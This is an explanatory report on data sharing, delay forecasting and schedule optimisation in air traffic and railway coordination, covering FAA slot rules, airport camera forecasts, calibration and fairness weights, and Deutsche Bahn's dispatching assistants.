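In 1993 the FAA began experiments in which airlines sent it live operational data, and a joint working group later developed new rules for assigning slots. The FAA introduced them at San Francisco and Newark on 23 January 1998, at LaGuardia and St Louis in April and at all major American airports in September. Under these rules, the FAA assigned slots by the published timetable, so an airline could report a late aircraft without losing its slot. When an airline could not use a slot, the software gave it to another airline and, where possible, gave the first airline a more useful one in return.

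In another of Butler's examples, airline A cancels one flight while the airport is landing an aircraft every five minutes. The table shows each airline's total delay in minutes.

| Airline | Before the cancellation | After it, old rules | After it, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| C | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 50 | 50 |

The total benefit is the same under both sets of rules, but the new rules give most of it to the airline that cancelled. *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) describes the reform as removing "(unintentional) disincentives" to report. The FAA had unintentionally rewarded airlines for not reporting, which is a good reason to check what any new coordination system rewards.

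### How much the data improved

Ball and colleagues calculated that, with the airlines' new messages, the FAA learned of cancellations an average of 48 minutes before scheduled departure instead of 29 minutes after, an improvement of 77 minutes. The 29-minute figure is partly hypothetical, because it assumes the old software would have treated a flight with no messages as cancelled as soon as its departure time passed. With a more realistic wait of two hours, the improvement rises to 93 minutes.

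Predictions of departure times improved less. On days with ground delay programmes, the average error over the last six hours before departure fell from 28.8 minutes in January 1998 to 26.0 in June 1999 for flights to San Francisco, and from 25.5 to 22.3 for flights to Newark. The errors had started to fall before the new rules took effect, although airlines had also begun sending data by then. An airline knows when it has cancelled a flight, but it often doesn't know exactly when a late one will be ready, so it can't report that time accurately even with a better incentive.

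The European results are also positive but uneven. Pickup and Huet studied the first 17 airports to adopt A-CDM fully. Average taxi times before take-off fell by 15 seconds to three minutes, but four airports could not show a significant reduction. Take-off times became more predictable at all 17. At Heathrow, the first 60 departures after a long disruption took an average of 20 minutes less than before. These are mostly comparisons over time, so other changes at the airports may explain some of the improvement.

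The study also found that flights faced less delay when more of the traffic through a congested area came from A-CDM airports. When none of the traffic came from these airports, a flight had a 22% chance of being delayed by at least 40 minutes. When 40% did, the chance was 4% for flights from A-CDM airports and 7% for the others. A-CDM may not explain all of this difference, because the congested areas may differ in other ways, such as where in Europe they are.

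Airports also seem to benefit directly from sharing data, which gives them a good reason to take part. Venice's share of delay was 97% of its share of slots before it began sending its departure estimates to the Network Manager, and 72% afterwards. But shares have to add up to 100%, so other airports must have taken a larger share of whatever delay remained.

Data quality can also fall again after it has improved. According to a Munich Airport report on German airports, staff shortages in 2022 and 2023 made ground handling less predictable and reduced the quality of target times. Most of the airports improved in 2024, after measures to stabilise turnarounds took effect. A forecasting system trained on data from a well-staffed year could therefore receive much poorer data the next year, even if nobody had changed the software.

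### Data sharing as a limit on airport AI

These problems still hold back AI at airports. At a 2025 webinar covered in AviationPros' *AI Tools Take Aim at Airport On-Time Performance Challenges*, Diederik Mink of ACI World, the airports' trade association, said that many airports still have fragmented data systems. He called for central integration and clear rules on who owns the data. The audience named integration with older systems as the biggest challenge, ahead of expertise and regulation. In 2026 the National Academies also said that airport AI is constrained partly by older systems that cannot easily exchange data, and that some uses depend on standardised formats.

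Mike Malik of the aviation data company Cirium gave a different explanation at the webinar. He recalled that 25 years earlier an airline or airport control centre already had plenty of data but could not act on it quickly enough. Cirium sells data analysis tools, so he has an interest in this view, but he may be partly right. The American history suggests that dishonest reporting is a further difficulty. A new network let airlines send cancellations, but they also needed rules that gave them a reason to report honestly. An airport could spend a great deal on integration and still receive target times that handlers have adjusted to suit themselves.

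One response is to rely less on people's reports. *Departure Manager improvement through Vision-based Predicted End of Ground handling Time* (Bremer, 2026) studied the use of cameras at Schiphol to predict when ground handling will finish. At the webinar, a representative of Assaia, which supplies such a system, claimed that it had saved two to six minutes per turnaround at American airports. Cameras make it harder to misreport a time, but footage of a loaded aircraft will not show that its pilot is stuck in traffic.

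### Recording the inputs to a decision

A month later, an auditor might ask why air traffic control gave the Heathrow flight a start-up time of 20:11. The final record shows when the aircraft left, but the decision at 19:40 depended on the data the software had then. To reconstruct that decision, the operator must have kept the target time of 20:00, the 20:30 slot and the 18-minute taxi estimate, along with the source of each. It also needs to know whether someone reported each value, or the software calculated it or filled it in by default.

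Calculating a value's age requires at least two timestamps, one for when someone observed or entered the value and one for when it reached the software. If a handler changed the target at 19:39 but the message arrived at 19:42, the handler was on time but the software still used the old value. The operator should also record any conflicting values the software rejected. It should record the software's version and settings too, because an update can produce a different answer from the same inputs. A log of acceptances and overrides, which members of Congress asked the FAA about, would cover only the last step.

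A shared picture normally shows only the latest values, so the operator has to keep this history separately. Jensen had to work from an incomplete history when he studied the ground delay programmes of 1998. The files showed when the FAA had applied a change but not when it took effect, which was typically about ten minutes later, so he used a 20-minute window to guess which changes in a flight's arrival time the FAA had caused. From 22 July that year the files also recorded when each change took effect, and later researchers no longer had to guess.

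## Forecasting disruption

Once the records agree, a coordination system can use them to forecast when an aircraft will land, how long its turnaround will take, how the runway queue will grow or how many landings a storm will allow. How far ahead a forecast is needed depends on who uses it. A planner working the day before has little more than the timetable, so *Pre-Tactical Flight-Delay and Turnaround Forecasting with Synthetic Aviation Data* (2025) tested models that use only scheduled times, airports, airline and aircraft type. An airline dispatcher needs a departure estimate about 90 minutes ahead, when the final flight plan sets the fuel load. A gate planner can still use a forecast made half an hour ahead.

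Queue forecasts are sensitive to small errors in estimated capacity. If 36 aircraft arrive in an hour at an airport that can land 30, six are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of them waits another 12 minutes. If a storm has cut capacity to 28, eight are still waiting, and the last waits another 17 minutes. Overestimating capacity by 7% therefore makes the forecast of that wait about 30% too short.

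### How a model learns from past flights

A model typically learns from a table with one row for each past flight. The row lists what staff knew before departure and the delay that followed. Beltman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically forecasting airline departure delay probability distributions for individual flights*, started from 286,000 flights by a large hub airline between January 2020 and August 2023. Their inputs include the passenger load, the wind, recent delays at the airport and the latest start-up time from air traffic control. One of the most influential is the part of the incoming aircraft's delay that the timetable cannot absorb:

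effective delay = arrival delay − (scheduled turnaround − minimum turnaround)

If an aircraft arrives 40 minutes late and has 65 minutes scheduled for a turnaround that needs at least 50, it can recover 15 minutes and passes on 25 minutes of delay. If the spare turnaround time exceeds the arrival delay, the delay passed on counts as zero.

A decision tree sorts past flights into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the incoming aircraft is more than 20 minutes late. For a new flight, it predicts the average delay in the matching group. A random forest combines many trees, each grown on a different sample of flights. Boosting grows trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Derie (2025), in *Dynamically Predicting Airliner’s Turnaround Time*, used boosted trees to predict a range of turnaround times for a European hub airline. The median error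 was 10 minutes just after the incoming aircraft took off and 8 minutes when it parked.

Tree-based models treat each flight as a separate row, although one delayed flight can delay others. Graph networks represent flights or airports as points and link those that can delay each other, so the forecast for one point depends partly on its neighbours. The gain can be small. In a test in *Aeolus* (2025), a dataset of flight delays, adding network information raised a model's score for ranking delayed flights above punctual ones from 67.23% to 67.94%, where guessing would give 50%. *LLM4Delay* (2025) points out that graph inputs often leave out causes such as congestion in the airspace around an airport.

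Railways use similar methods. The model in *Deep Learning to Identify the Spatio-Temporal Cascading Effects of Train Delays* (2025) predicts whether a train will be late and, if so, by how much. It then uses that result in its next prediction, so an early mistake can spread through the rest of the forecast.

A coordination system depends on weather models to anticipate storms. Forecasting centres produce an ensemble of forecasts by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If a storm blocks a route in 30 of 50 runs, the estimated chance of a blockage is 60%. Probabilistic AI models learn from past weather to produce a similar range of outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models beat the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather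 Forecasts' physics-based ensemble on extreme heat, including records. Several earlier studies found physics-based models better at extremes, but those studies tested forecasts of a single value. Heat matters to railways and power grids, though success with heat may not carry over to thunderstorms, which are much smaller and shorter-lived.

### Why one predicted time is not enough

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit or miss an airport, which can land 20 aircraft an hour if it hits and 40 if it misses. An operator that plans for the average of 30 will either have ten aircraft too many each hour or waste ten landing slots. If planners know about both possibilities, they can hold flights at nearby airports, ready to leave at short notice if the storm misses.

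Mean absolute error, the usual measure of accuracy, does not distinguish an occasional large error from consistent moderate ones. It is the average gap between forecast and outcome, whether early or late. Three forecasts that are off by 2, 4 and 18 minutes have a mean absolute error of 8 minutes, and so do three that are off by 7, 8 and 9. But the 18-minute error is much more likely to make somebody miss a connection.

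Forecasts can instead give probabilities, which are useful only if they are honest. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. Among all the hours for which a model gives a 30% chance of disruption, about 30% should turn out disrupted. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives the long-run average every hour is calibrated but no help in planning a particular day. The Brier score also rewards a model for telling risky hours from safe ones:

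Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability for hour i, oᵢ is 1 if disruption occurred and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of hours. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice is p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% but announces 60% to be safe worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

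A model can forecast a departure time as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual time in a stated share of cases. Conformal prediction, which *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (2026) applies to ambulance journeys, is one way to set the interval's width. Engineers keep some past cases out of the training data and measure the model's errors on them. If 90% of the errors are 14 minutes or less, a forecast of 18:40 becomes an interval from 18:26 to 18:54.

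This gives the promised 90% coverage only if new cases resemble the old ones. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that this condition can fail when each observation depends on the one before. Airport delays have this kind of dependence. The 90% is also an average. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) explains that an interval of fixed width tends to be too wide in calm conditions and too narrow in uncertain ones. If one day in ten is stormy, the interval could contain 94% of outcomes on calm days and only 50% on stormy ones, and still contain about 90% overall. The ambulance study also considers methods that adjust the width to conditions.

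Beltman and colleagues chose a slightly less accurate model of flight delays because its predicted ranges were more reliable. At 90 minutes before departure, one of their boosted models had the lowest mean absolute error, 8.20 minutes, but its predicted range contained the actual delay for only 7% of flights. The random forest they chose had an error of 8.46 minutes, and its range contained the actual delay for 76% of flights. Even this range seems too narrow, since it came from a thousand separate estimates and still missed the actual delay for about one flight in four.

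### When most alarms are false

Forecasts often reach a control room as alarms, and alarms for rare events are frequently wrong. Suppose disruption occurs in 5% of hours, and a system raises an alarm in 90% of those hours and in 10% of quiet hours. Over 1,000 hours, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 68% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
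| Disrupted hours | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Quiet hours | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct. Staff in a control room that works around the clock would get more than three alarms a day, and about one of them would be correct. Each alarm might require them to call in a reserve crew or move an aircraft to another gate. After a few weeks they might well start to ignore the alarms.

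The supplier could truthfully call this system 90% accurate, because it is right in 900 of the 1,000 hours, but a system that never raised an alarm would be right in 950 of them, making it 95% accurate.

The operator can ask for stronger evidence before the system raises an alarm. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 2% of quiet hours but lowers detection to 70%. Then about 65% of alarms are correct (35 of 54), but the system misses 15 disruptions instead of five. The stricter setting is cheaper only if a missed disruption costs less than about eight times as much as a false alarm. The operator should choose the setting, since it knows these costs better than the supplier does.

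An alarm is also more likely to be correct when disruptions are more common. If 40% of hours during a stormy week are disrupted, 86% of the original system's alarms are correct, with no change to the software. A calibrated probability on the screen would show staff how likely each alarm is to be correct.

### Forecasts in use at airports and airlines

Schiphol's camera system, Deep Turnaround, follows about 30 processes around a parked aircraft, such as fuelling and loading. In Passenger Terminal Today, an airport manager says the system predicts when a flight will be ready more accurately than the handlers can. According to the article, it can detect delays up to 40 minutes before the target departure time.

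Bremer compared the camera forecasts with the handlers' target times for 10,545 turnarounds in August 2024. The cameras were more accurate only in about the last 27 minutes before handling finished, and half the turnarounds had no camera forecast until about 28 minutes before the end. With 20 minutes left, the cameras were more accurate for 85% of turnarounds. The airport's claim is therefore right only for the final stage of a turnaround, and planners have more options earlier.

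One Transavia flight shows both the value and the limits of the camera forecasts. Its target time was 12:40 until 12:34, when the handler changed it to 12:50. At 12:12, the camera system had predicted 12:45. Handling finished at 12:50, but at 12:49 the camera forecast jumped to 12:55. The cameras show whether a boarding bridge is still attached but not whether anyone is still boarding, so the software tends to treat a bridge that stays attached late as a delay.

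A more accurate forecast can also disrupt the plan that depends on it. Bremer replayed the month through a simplified version of a new departure planning tool for Schiphol. With every camera update used, flights gave up 22.6% fewer slots, but late changes to the departure order increased by 18.6%. He then tried 228 ways of filtering the updates, and 55 improved all five of his measures. He found and tested these on the same month, so some of the improvement may be luck, and the month contained only normal operations.

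Beltman and colleagues compared their random forest with the statistical model the airline already used, which averages past flights of the same series. They also tested it on 15 flights in October 2023, and its 90-minute forecasts were off by an average of 5.7 minutes. It overestimated one delay by 15 minutes because staff hurried the flight to deliver an important part.

Finnair has a tool for predicting weather delays, built by Silo AI, which the chipmaker AMD later bought. AMD says the tool accurately predicts major delays 12 hours in advance. To judge this claim, an outsider would need to know how many delays the tool misses and how many of its predicted delays never happen. The tool is also fairly old, since AMD's *Finnair and Silo AI Improve Situational Awareness of Air Traffic* (2019) announced it before the pandemic and before Russia closed its airspace to European airlines.

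The supplier of SMART has a longer record at Alaska Airlines, which has used its Flyways tool since 2021. The airline says Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel a year (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). These figures are hard to reconcile, because the FAA's results for SMART work out to about 470 gallons per hour saved, and at that rate a million gallons would correspond to only about 2,100 hours. The airline's figure for hours may cover several years. Neither figure measures how accurate the forecasts were.

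| Forecast | Compared with | Result | Who produced the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure delay, 90 minutes ahead (Beltman and colleagues) | The airline's existing model | Mean absolute error of 8.46 minutes against 9.51 | Researchers, one of them at KLM, using an airline's data |
| End of ground handling (Bremer) | Handlers' target times | More accurate in the last 27 minutes | A thesis at Dutch air traffic control, using the airport's data |
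| Turnaround time (Derie) | Actual turnaround times | Median error of 8 to 10 minutes | A thesis with a mentor at the airline SWISS |
| Weather delays, 12 hours ahead (AMD) | – | "Accurately" | Supplier only |
| Flight routes at Alaska Airlines (Rose) | – | About a million gallons saved a year | Operator only |

### Drift and rare events

Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions change from those in the training data. A new timetable may leave less time between flights, or an airspace closure may send traffic through a region that used to be quiet. The software still works as before, but the relationships it learned no longer hold.

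Old data can distort some forecasts while making others more accurate. Beltman and colleagues trained a random forest on flight data that included the pandemic, when passenger numbers were very low. As a result, the model produced an odd cluster of forecasts for departures about five minutes early. Removing the pandemic flights eliminated the cluster but made the forecasts worse overall because the model had less data to learn from.

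Their test could not measure drift well. They chose the test days at random from the whole period, so the model had usually trained on days shortly before and after each one. Training on flights through 2022 and testing on 2023 flights would have been closer to real use.

An operator can look for drift by tracking the average error, but a small shift takes many flights to detect. If individual forecasts typically miss by 12 minutes, the average over n flights is uncertain by about 12/√n minutes, so a two-minute shift becomes reasonably clear after about 150 flights. A large hub may have that many departures by midday, whereas a route with one flight a day needs five months. In practice the operator needs more data than this, because flights on the same day share the same weather.

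Moving a model to a new place can cause similar problems. On its *Deep turnaround* page, Schiphol promises "instant reliable predictions" at a new stand with a similar camera view. But Bremer found that the pattern of errors differed even between piers at Schiphol. Engineers would need to check the forecasts at each new site before planners relied on them.

Rare events are even harder to forecast because there are few examples to learn from. Beltman and colleagues suggest their data may have contained too little extreme fog for the models to learn its effect. They also removed the longest 1% of delays, which left a maximum of 97 minutes. A random forest averages past outcomes, so theirs could not predict a two-hour delay. The model underestimated delays of more than 15 minutes by almost 10 minutes on average. They also excluded flights delayed by causes they considered unpredictable, such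 as technical faults, so the error in a working control room would probably be higher than 8.46 minutes.

### Whether more data helps when it matters most

Rich data like SMART's 200 streams can help forecasts on bad days. Beltman and colleagues' model had a mean absolute error 11% lower than the airline's model, and a root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, 36% lower. The improvement was therefore greatest for badly delayed flights, where the old model was of little use. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers cleaned their data, since they say only that both models covered the same period.

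New data does not always improve a forecast, though. Between 30 and 15 minutes before departure, the error grew for 46% of flights, and for 26% the model became more confident as it became less accurate. For one flight, the model gave growing weight to an 11-minute start-up delay, but a minute after the last forecast, air traffic control moved the start-up time to five minutes early.

Adding more streams also does not add storms to the record. Suppose an airport has data on ten storms, five of which caused serious disruption, and 200 yes-or-no streams. Even if every stream were as random as a coin toss, about two would match the outcome in at least nine of the ten storms. A model could easily end up using these chance matches as warnings. Engineers normally guard against this by testing the model on storms left out of its training data, but with ten storms they can spare only two or three.

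Storms can also degrade the data, for instance when busy handlers stop updating their target times. A data stream is most useful if it reveals a cause of disruption that the others miss and keeps working in bad weather. An operator can test this by rerunning the forecasts for the worst days without that stream. If the errors barely change, the stream added little on those days, though it may still be useful on ordinary ones.

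## Changing schedules, and deciding who waits

When a forecast shows that too many aircraft or trains will need the same runway or track, someone has to decide which of them waits. Coordination systems usually treat this as an optimisation problem, and the software searches the possible plans for the one with the least delay. Somebody first has to choose how to count delay, and that choice largely determines who waits.

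### The problem in symbols

Suppose a storm cuts the number of landings at several airports. Divide the afternoon into short periods, and let x(f,t) equal 1 if flight f lands in period t and 0 if it does not. Let s(f) be the period in which flight f should land, w(f) the cost of delaying it by one period, and C(t) the number of landings an airport can handle in period t. The software chooses the values of x to

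minimise Σ w(f) × (t − s(f)) × x(f,t), summed over all flights and periods

subject to these constraints:

- Each flight lands exactly once, and not before s(f): Σ x(f,t) = 1, summed over the periods from s(f) onwards.
- No airport exceeds its capacity: Σ x(f,t) ≤ C(t) in every period, summed over the flights bound for that airport.
- No aircraft or crew is in two places at once: L(g) ≥ L(f) + m(f,g) whenever the same aircraft or crew operates flight f and then flight g.

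Here L(f) is the period in which flight f lands, and m(f,g) is the shortest possible time between the two landings, which covers the turnaround and the second flight. To choose routes or gates as well, the modeller gives x another index, so that x(f,r,t) equals 1 if flight f takes route r and lands in period t. On a railway, trains replace flights and stretches of track replace runways.

Many models of air traffic flow build on one that Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson published in 1998. It covers the capacity of the airspace as well as the airports, and assigns separate costs to delay on the ground and delay in the air. It does not choose routes, as Balakrishnan and Chandran explain in a later paper.

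The variables in Bertsimas and Stock Patterson's model record whether a flight has reached a piece of airspace *by* a certain time. A flight that has arrived by 14:10 has also arrived by 14:15, so each variable changes only once, from 0 to 1. A solver usually begins by allowing fractions, such as half a flight at 14:10 and half at 14:15, and then looks for a plan in whole numbers. With these variables, the first answer is often nearly in whole numbers, which helps the solver. Bertsimas and Stock Patterson also showed that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, operators often have to accept a plan that is close to the best one.

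### How long to hold one flight

In the model, capacity is known, but during a storm it is uncertain. Consider a flight that is ready to leave for an airport closed by a storm. The storm will clear between 30 and 90 minutes after the flight's normal arrival time, and every moment in that range is equally likely. If the flight arrives before the storm clears, it circles, and each minute of circling adds a penalty of 3. If it arrives after the storm has cleared, each minute it waited needlessly on the ground adds a penalty of 1.

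Let p be the chance that the storm clears before the flight arrives. Holding the flight for one more minute saves 3 if the storm is still there and loses 1 if it has gone, so the expected saving is 3(1 − p) and the expected loss is p. These are equal when p = 0.75, so the best hold is the 75th percentile of the clearing time, or 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 75 minutes.

With this hold, the flight has a 25% chance of circling, for an average of 7.5 minutes, which adds 0.25 × 7.5 × 3 = 5.6 to the expected cost. It has a 75% chance of waiting too long, by an average of 22.5 minutes, which adds 16.9. The total is 22.5.

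| Hold | Expected cost of circling | Expected cost of needless waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, the average clearing time | 22.5 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| 65 minutes, from an overconfident forecast | 15.6 | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| 75 minutes, the best hold | 5.6 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| 90 minutes, so the flight never circles | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

The 65-minute hold comes from a forecast that the storm will clear between 50 and 70 minutes after the normal arrival time. The forecast has the right midpoint but is poorly calibrated because its range is too narrow. A planner who believed it would expect the hold to have a cost of 7.5. The true expected cost is 25.8, about 15% more than with the best hold, and the chance of circling rises from 25% to 42%.

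The best hold also depends on the costs. If a minute in the air cost nine times as much as a minute on the ground, the best hold would rise to 84 minutes. The storm and the forecast would be the same, but passengers would wait longer because somebody had changed a number in the settings.

### Plans that keep changing

Conditions change while people carry out a plan, so the software solves the problem again with new data. Suppose the flight is still on the ground when a better forecast shows that the storm will clear between 70 and 90 minutes after the normal arrival time. The best hold is now 85 minutes, and passengers who expected to wait 75 minutes must wait another ten. If the new forecast is for 50 to 70 minutes instead, the best hold falls to 65, and anyone who has gone to dinner may miss the flight.

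A new plan may be better than the last and still cause trouble, because a gate change means that a crew has to move its equipment and passengers have to walk. The software accounts for this disruption only if somebody includes it. News.at's *Deutsche Bahn investiert in bessere Auskünfte* reports that late platform changes at German stations regularly cause stress for hundreds of travellers, who have a few minutes to reach another platform. Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway company, plans to show such changes in its app after about two seconds instead of 60, according to ZDFheute's *Deutsche Bahn will Kundenkommunikation mit KI verbessern*. This will give travellers almost a minute more to walk but won't reduce the number of platform changes.

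A plan can also change when hardly anything has happened. Suppose the solver finds a plan with 200 minutes of delay and can prove that no plan has less than 185. The operator may well accept it, since its delay is within 10% of the best possible. But a very different plan might also be that close, and the solver could return that one a few minutes later.

One remedy is to charge for changes:

minimise weighted delay + λ × number of changes from the last plan

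If λ is 5, the software moves a flight to another gate only when this saves more than five weighted minutes. This penalty can rise as departure approaches, because few people notice a gate change three hours ahead. If it is too high, the operator will be left with a plan based on an old forecast. Bremer's replay of a month at Schiphol showed the same trade-off between using fresh forecasts and keeping the departure order stable.

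### The weights decide who waits

Suppose a storm leaves three flights with landing slots at 17:05, 17:15 and 17:25. The Boston flight is due at 17:00 with 100 passengers. A regional flight from a small airport is due at 17:01 with 50 passengers, 20 of whom will miss a connection if it lands after 17:10. The Chicago flight is due at 17:02 with 180 passengers.

| Aim | Order of landing | Passenger-minutes of delay | Missed connections |
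|---|---|---|---|
| Least total delay, all flights equal | Any order | 3,240 to 5,840 | 0 or 20 |
| Least delay per passenger | Chicago, Boston, regional | 3,240 | 20 |
| Original schedule | Boston, regional, Chicago | 5,340 | 20 |
| Protect connections, then passengers' time | Regional, Chicago, Boston | 5,040 | 0 |

The three flights' delays total 42 minutes in every possible order. Software that minimises total delay therefore cannot rank the orders, and it might choose the first one it finds. Each of the other aims in the table gives a definite answer, with a different flight last.

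In a real network, the order also affects total delay, because a late aircraft can delay its next flight. If the Chicago aircraft had another flight to make and no spare time, landing it first instead of last would avoid a further 20 minutes of delay later in the day. Software that minimised total delay would therefore land it first, even though it was last in the original schedule.

The same question applies to SMART. In its fact sheet, the FAA says it expects the tool to help airlines and officials agree on "the most efficient routes and departure times". The most efficient route for one flight may use airspace that two others need, so the result depends on how much weight the software gives to each flight's time and fuel. To judge whether SMART treated it fairly, an airline would need to see those weights as well as the recommended routes.

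### Rationing by schedule, and its rivals

The FAA's ground delay programmes, which assign landing slots by the published timetable, avoid some of this difficulty by letting airlines rearrange their own flights among their own slots. If one airline operates both the Boston and the regional flight, it can give the regional flight the 17:05 slot and save all 20 connections without the FAA having to know about them. The swap adds 500 passenger-minutes of delay overall, because the 100 people from Boston wait ten minutes longer and the 50 on the regional flight wait ten minutes less.

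*An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (2013) calls the realisation that airlines are the best judges of efficiency a "conceptual breakthrough". It also quotes an earlier paper's observation that most proposals to reduce delay costs by optimisation remain unused, ostensibly because of fairness. This is understandable, because a plan that saves 100 minutes of delay overall may do so by cutting one airline's delay by 300 minutes and adding 200 to its competitor's, and the competitor is unlikely to agree.

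Rationing by schedule still favours some airlines over others. An airline with 40 slots in an afternoon can rearrange its flights in many ways, while one with two slots can only swap them. The timetable also reflects who obtained the popular arrival times years ago. A ground delay programme can hold only flights that have not yet left. When a storm forms at short notice, long flights are already in the air, so short flights, many of them from smaller airports, take the delay.

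Researchers have tried to build fairness into the optimisation itself, but they mean different things by it. *Delay Mitigation in Air Traffic Flow Management* (2020) criticises several models for treating fairness as equal delay without defining it properly. The definition matters in practice because delay can be divided equally between airlines or between flights. Suppose a storm causes 900 minutes of delay for two airlines, one with 90 flights and the other with ten. If each airline takes half, the large airline's flights are five minutes late on average and the small airline's are 45 minutes late. If each flight takes an equal share, they are all nine minutes late.

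Small airports can get the longest delays even when nobody intends it. If the software minimises passenger-minutes, the regional flight in the example lands last, and it will probably land last in the next storm too. A modeller can limit this by squaring each delay before adding them up. One flight delayed by 30 minutes then counts as 900, while three flights delayed by ten minutes each count as 300 together, so the software spreads the delay more widely. Squaring limits very long waits on a single day, but someone has to keep a running total to notice that the same town's flights have waited longest all winter.

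*A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality of Interacting Air Traffic* (2025) reviews other models, by Keskin and Zografos, Feng, and Dalmau, that combine fairness between airlines with preserving connections and reducing environmental harm. Some are bi-objective and show how much of one aim the operator must give up to gain more of another. Others are lexicographic, which means they satisfy the most important aim first and use the next one only to choose among plans that tie. A lexicographic model that put connections first would delay 1,000 people to save one connection, although a limit on the longest delay would prevent the worst cases.

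*A Market for Air Traffic Flow Management* (Vazirani, 2011) makes a more radical proposal, which is to let airlines pay to reduce delays. Each airline supplies one number per flight and pays the market price for a shorter delay. Vazirani argues that airlines know best which flights matter, and he says his approach sidesteps the issue of fairness, since whoever pays waits less. The later paper on an incentive-compatible market has a similar design, in which the airlines pay the FAA. It aims to make honest reporting the airline's best policy, which the older slot rules did not. But an airline would presumably pay to protect a connection only up to what a missed one costs the airline. If a passenger misses a funeral, most of the harm falls on her, and the market would not account for it.

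### Train dispatching in Germany and Switzerland

On a railway, the usual question is which of two trains goes first. DB InfraGO, the part of Deutsche Bahn that runs the tracks, has been testing a coordination system called ADA-PMB since 2020, starting with Berlin's suburban railway. Later pilots have included lines shared by suburban, regional, long-distance and freight trains, which are harder to coordinate because they run at different speeds.

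Zieger and Richta (2025) describe their employer's system in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*. The software takes a snapshot of the tracks, closures, timetable and train positions, then lists the possible routes and speeds for each train. Even a short stretch between two main signals can give ten speed profiles, depending on where the train brakes and accelerates, so the choices multiply quickly. The solver then minimises delay at the trains' scheduled stops, weighted by each train's priority. It usually plans about 20 minutes ahead, since too much can change after that, and has 60 seconds to find a plan. The software discards any plan that it cannot prove to be within 10% of the best.

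Because the calculation grows so fast, DB InfraGO divides the network into areas and solves each one separately. This can lead to poor decisions at the boundaries. If a fast train overtakes a slow one in one area, the software for the next area must receive that information, or it may make a third train wait for both. Neighbouring areas therefore exchange their results, but they finish calculating at different times, and it may take several rounds before the plans stop changing.

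Machine learning plays only a small part in this. It predicts speed profiles to give the solver a good starting point, which improves performance by up to about 10%, according to conference slides by Richta (2025). The company also tried using it to predict the order of trains, but this made no significant difference.

DB InfraGO had a legal reason not to rely on machine learning alone. It must not discriminate between train companies, which include Deutsche Bahn's own subsidiaries and their competitors. A learned model might produce good plans, but the company would struggle to show a competitor why its train had waited. Richta (2025) reports in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* that with an explicit objective and constraints, the company could explain how the system works to the Federal Network Agency, the German regulator. The regulator can then inspect the weights in the objective, though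 it may still disagree with them. For example, a rule that favours fast trains would make slow ones wait whichever company ran them.

ADA-PMB also leaves out the basic model's constraint for trains that need the same vehicle or staff, partly because the data is unavailable. It could therefore recommend holding a train whose driver is due to take another one out ten minutes later. The plan would account for the delay to the first train but not the second, unless a member of staff noticed.

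The train dispatcher and the controller must agree before anything changes. The dispatcher, who oversees a whole corridor, reads the recommendation in a separate window, finds the trains on the main screen and decides whether the advice is sensible. The dispatcher then telephones the controller (called a "signal setter" at Deutsche Bahn), who is responsible for safety in a smaller area. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that this process is cumbersome and that recommendations go unused when many conflicts occur at once, which is when dispatchers most need help.

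The company plans to put the recommendations into its main control system, so that the dispatcher and the controller can each accept or reject them with a click. Soland's *DB InfraGo completes IT system migration* reports that the new control system this requires has since gone live. Where no dispatcher is watching, recommendations can go straight to the controller, as they began to do between Munich and Lindau in 2025. Those controllers now get help they lacked before, but one person has to judge both whether a change is safe and whether it is a good idea.

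DB InfraGO has published one measurement of the software's effect. Around Frankfurt, trains merged in the recommended order in 7,183 of 10,231 cases, or about 70%. Those trains gained an average of about 100 seconds over trains that merged in a different order. The gain varied widely, from largest at Hanau West to weak at Frankfurt's main station. The 70% and 100-second figures also appear in Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024), so they probably describe an earlier version of the software.

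These figures are encouraging but do not show that the software saved the time. Dispatchers may have rejected the advice mainly in difficult situations, when trains would have lost time anyway. A dispatcher who would have chosen the same order without help also counts as having followed the recommendation.

Deutsche Bahn's train-operating side has a separate tool, KI Dispo, for its own dispatchers. Through reinforcement learning, the software learns by trial and error on a simulated railway. Dispatchers can see the likely effect of a decision up to an hour ahead and keep full authority to act. KI Dispo is meant to improve punctuality for passengers, while ADA-PMB is meant to improve it across the network.

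The two aims can conflict. Suppose a train with 200 people on board could wait three minutes for 40 passengers from a late connection, who would otherwise wait 30 minutes for the next train. Holding it delays those on board by a total of 600 passenger-minutes and saves the connecting passengers 1,200. But a system that counts only trains' delays would not hold the train, because doing so would make a punctual train three minutes late.

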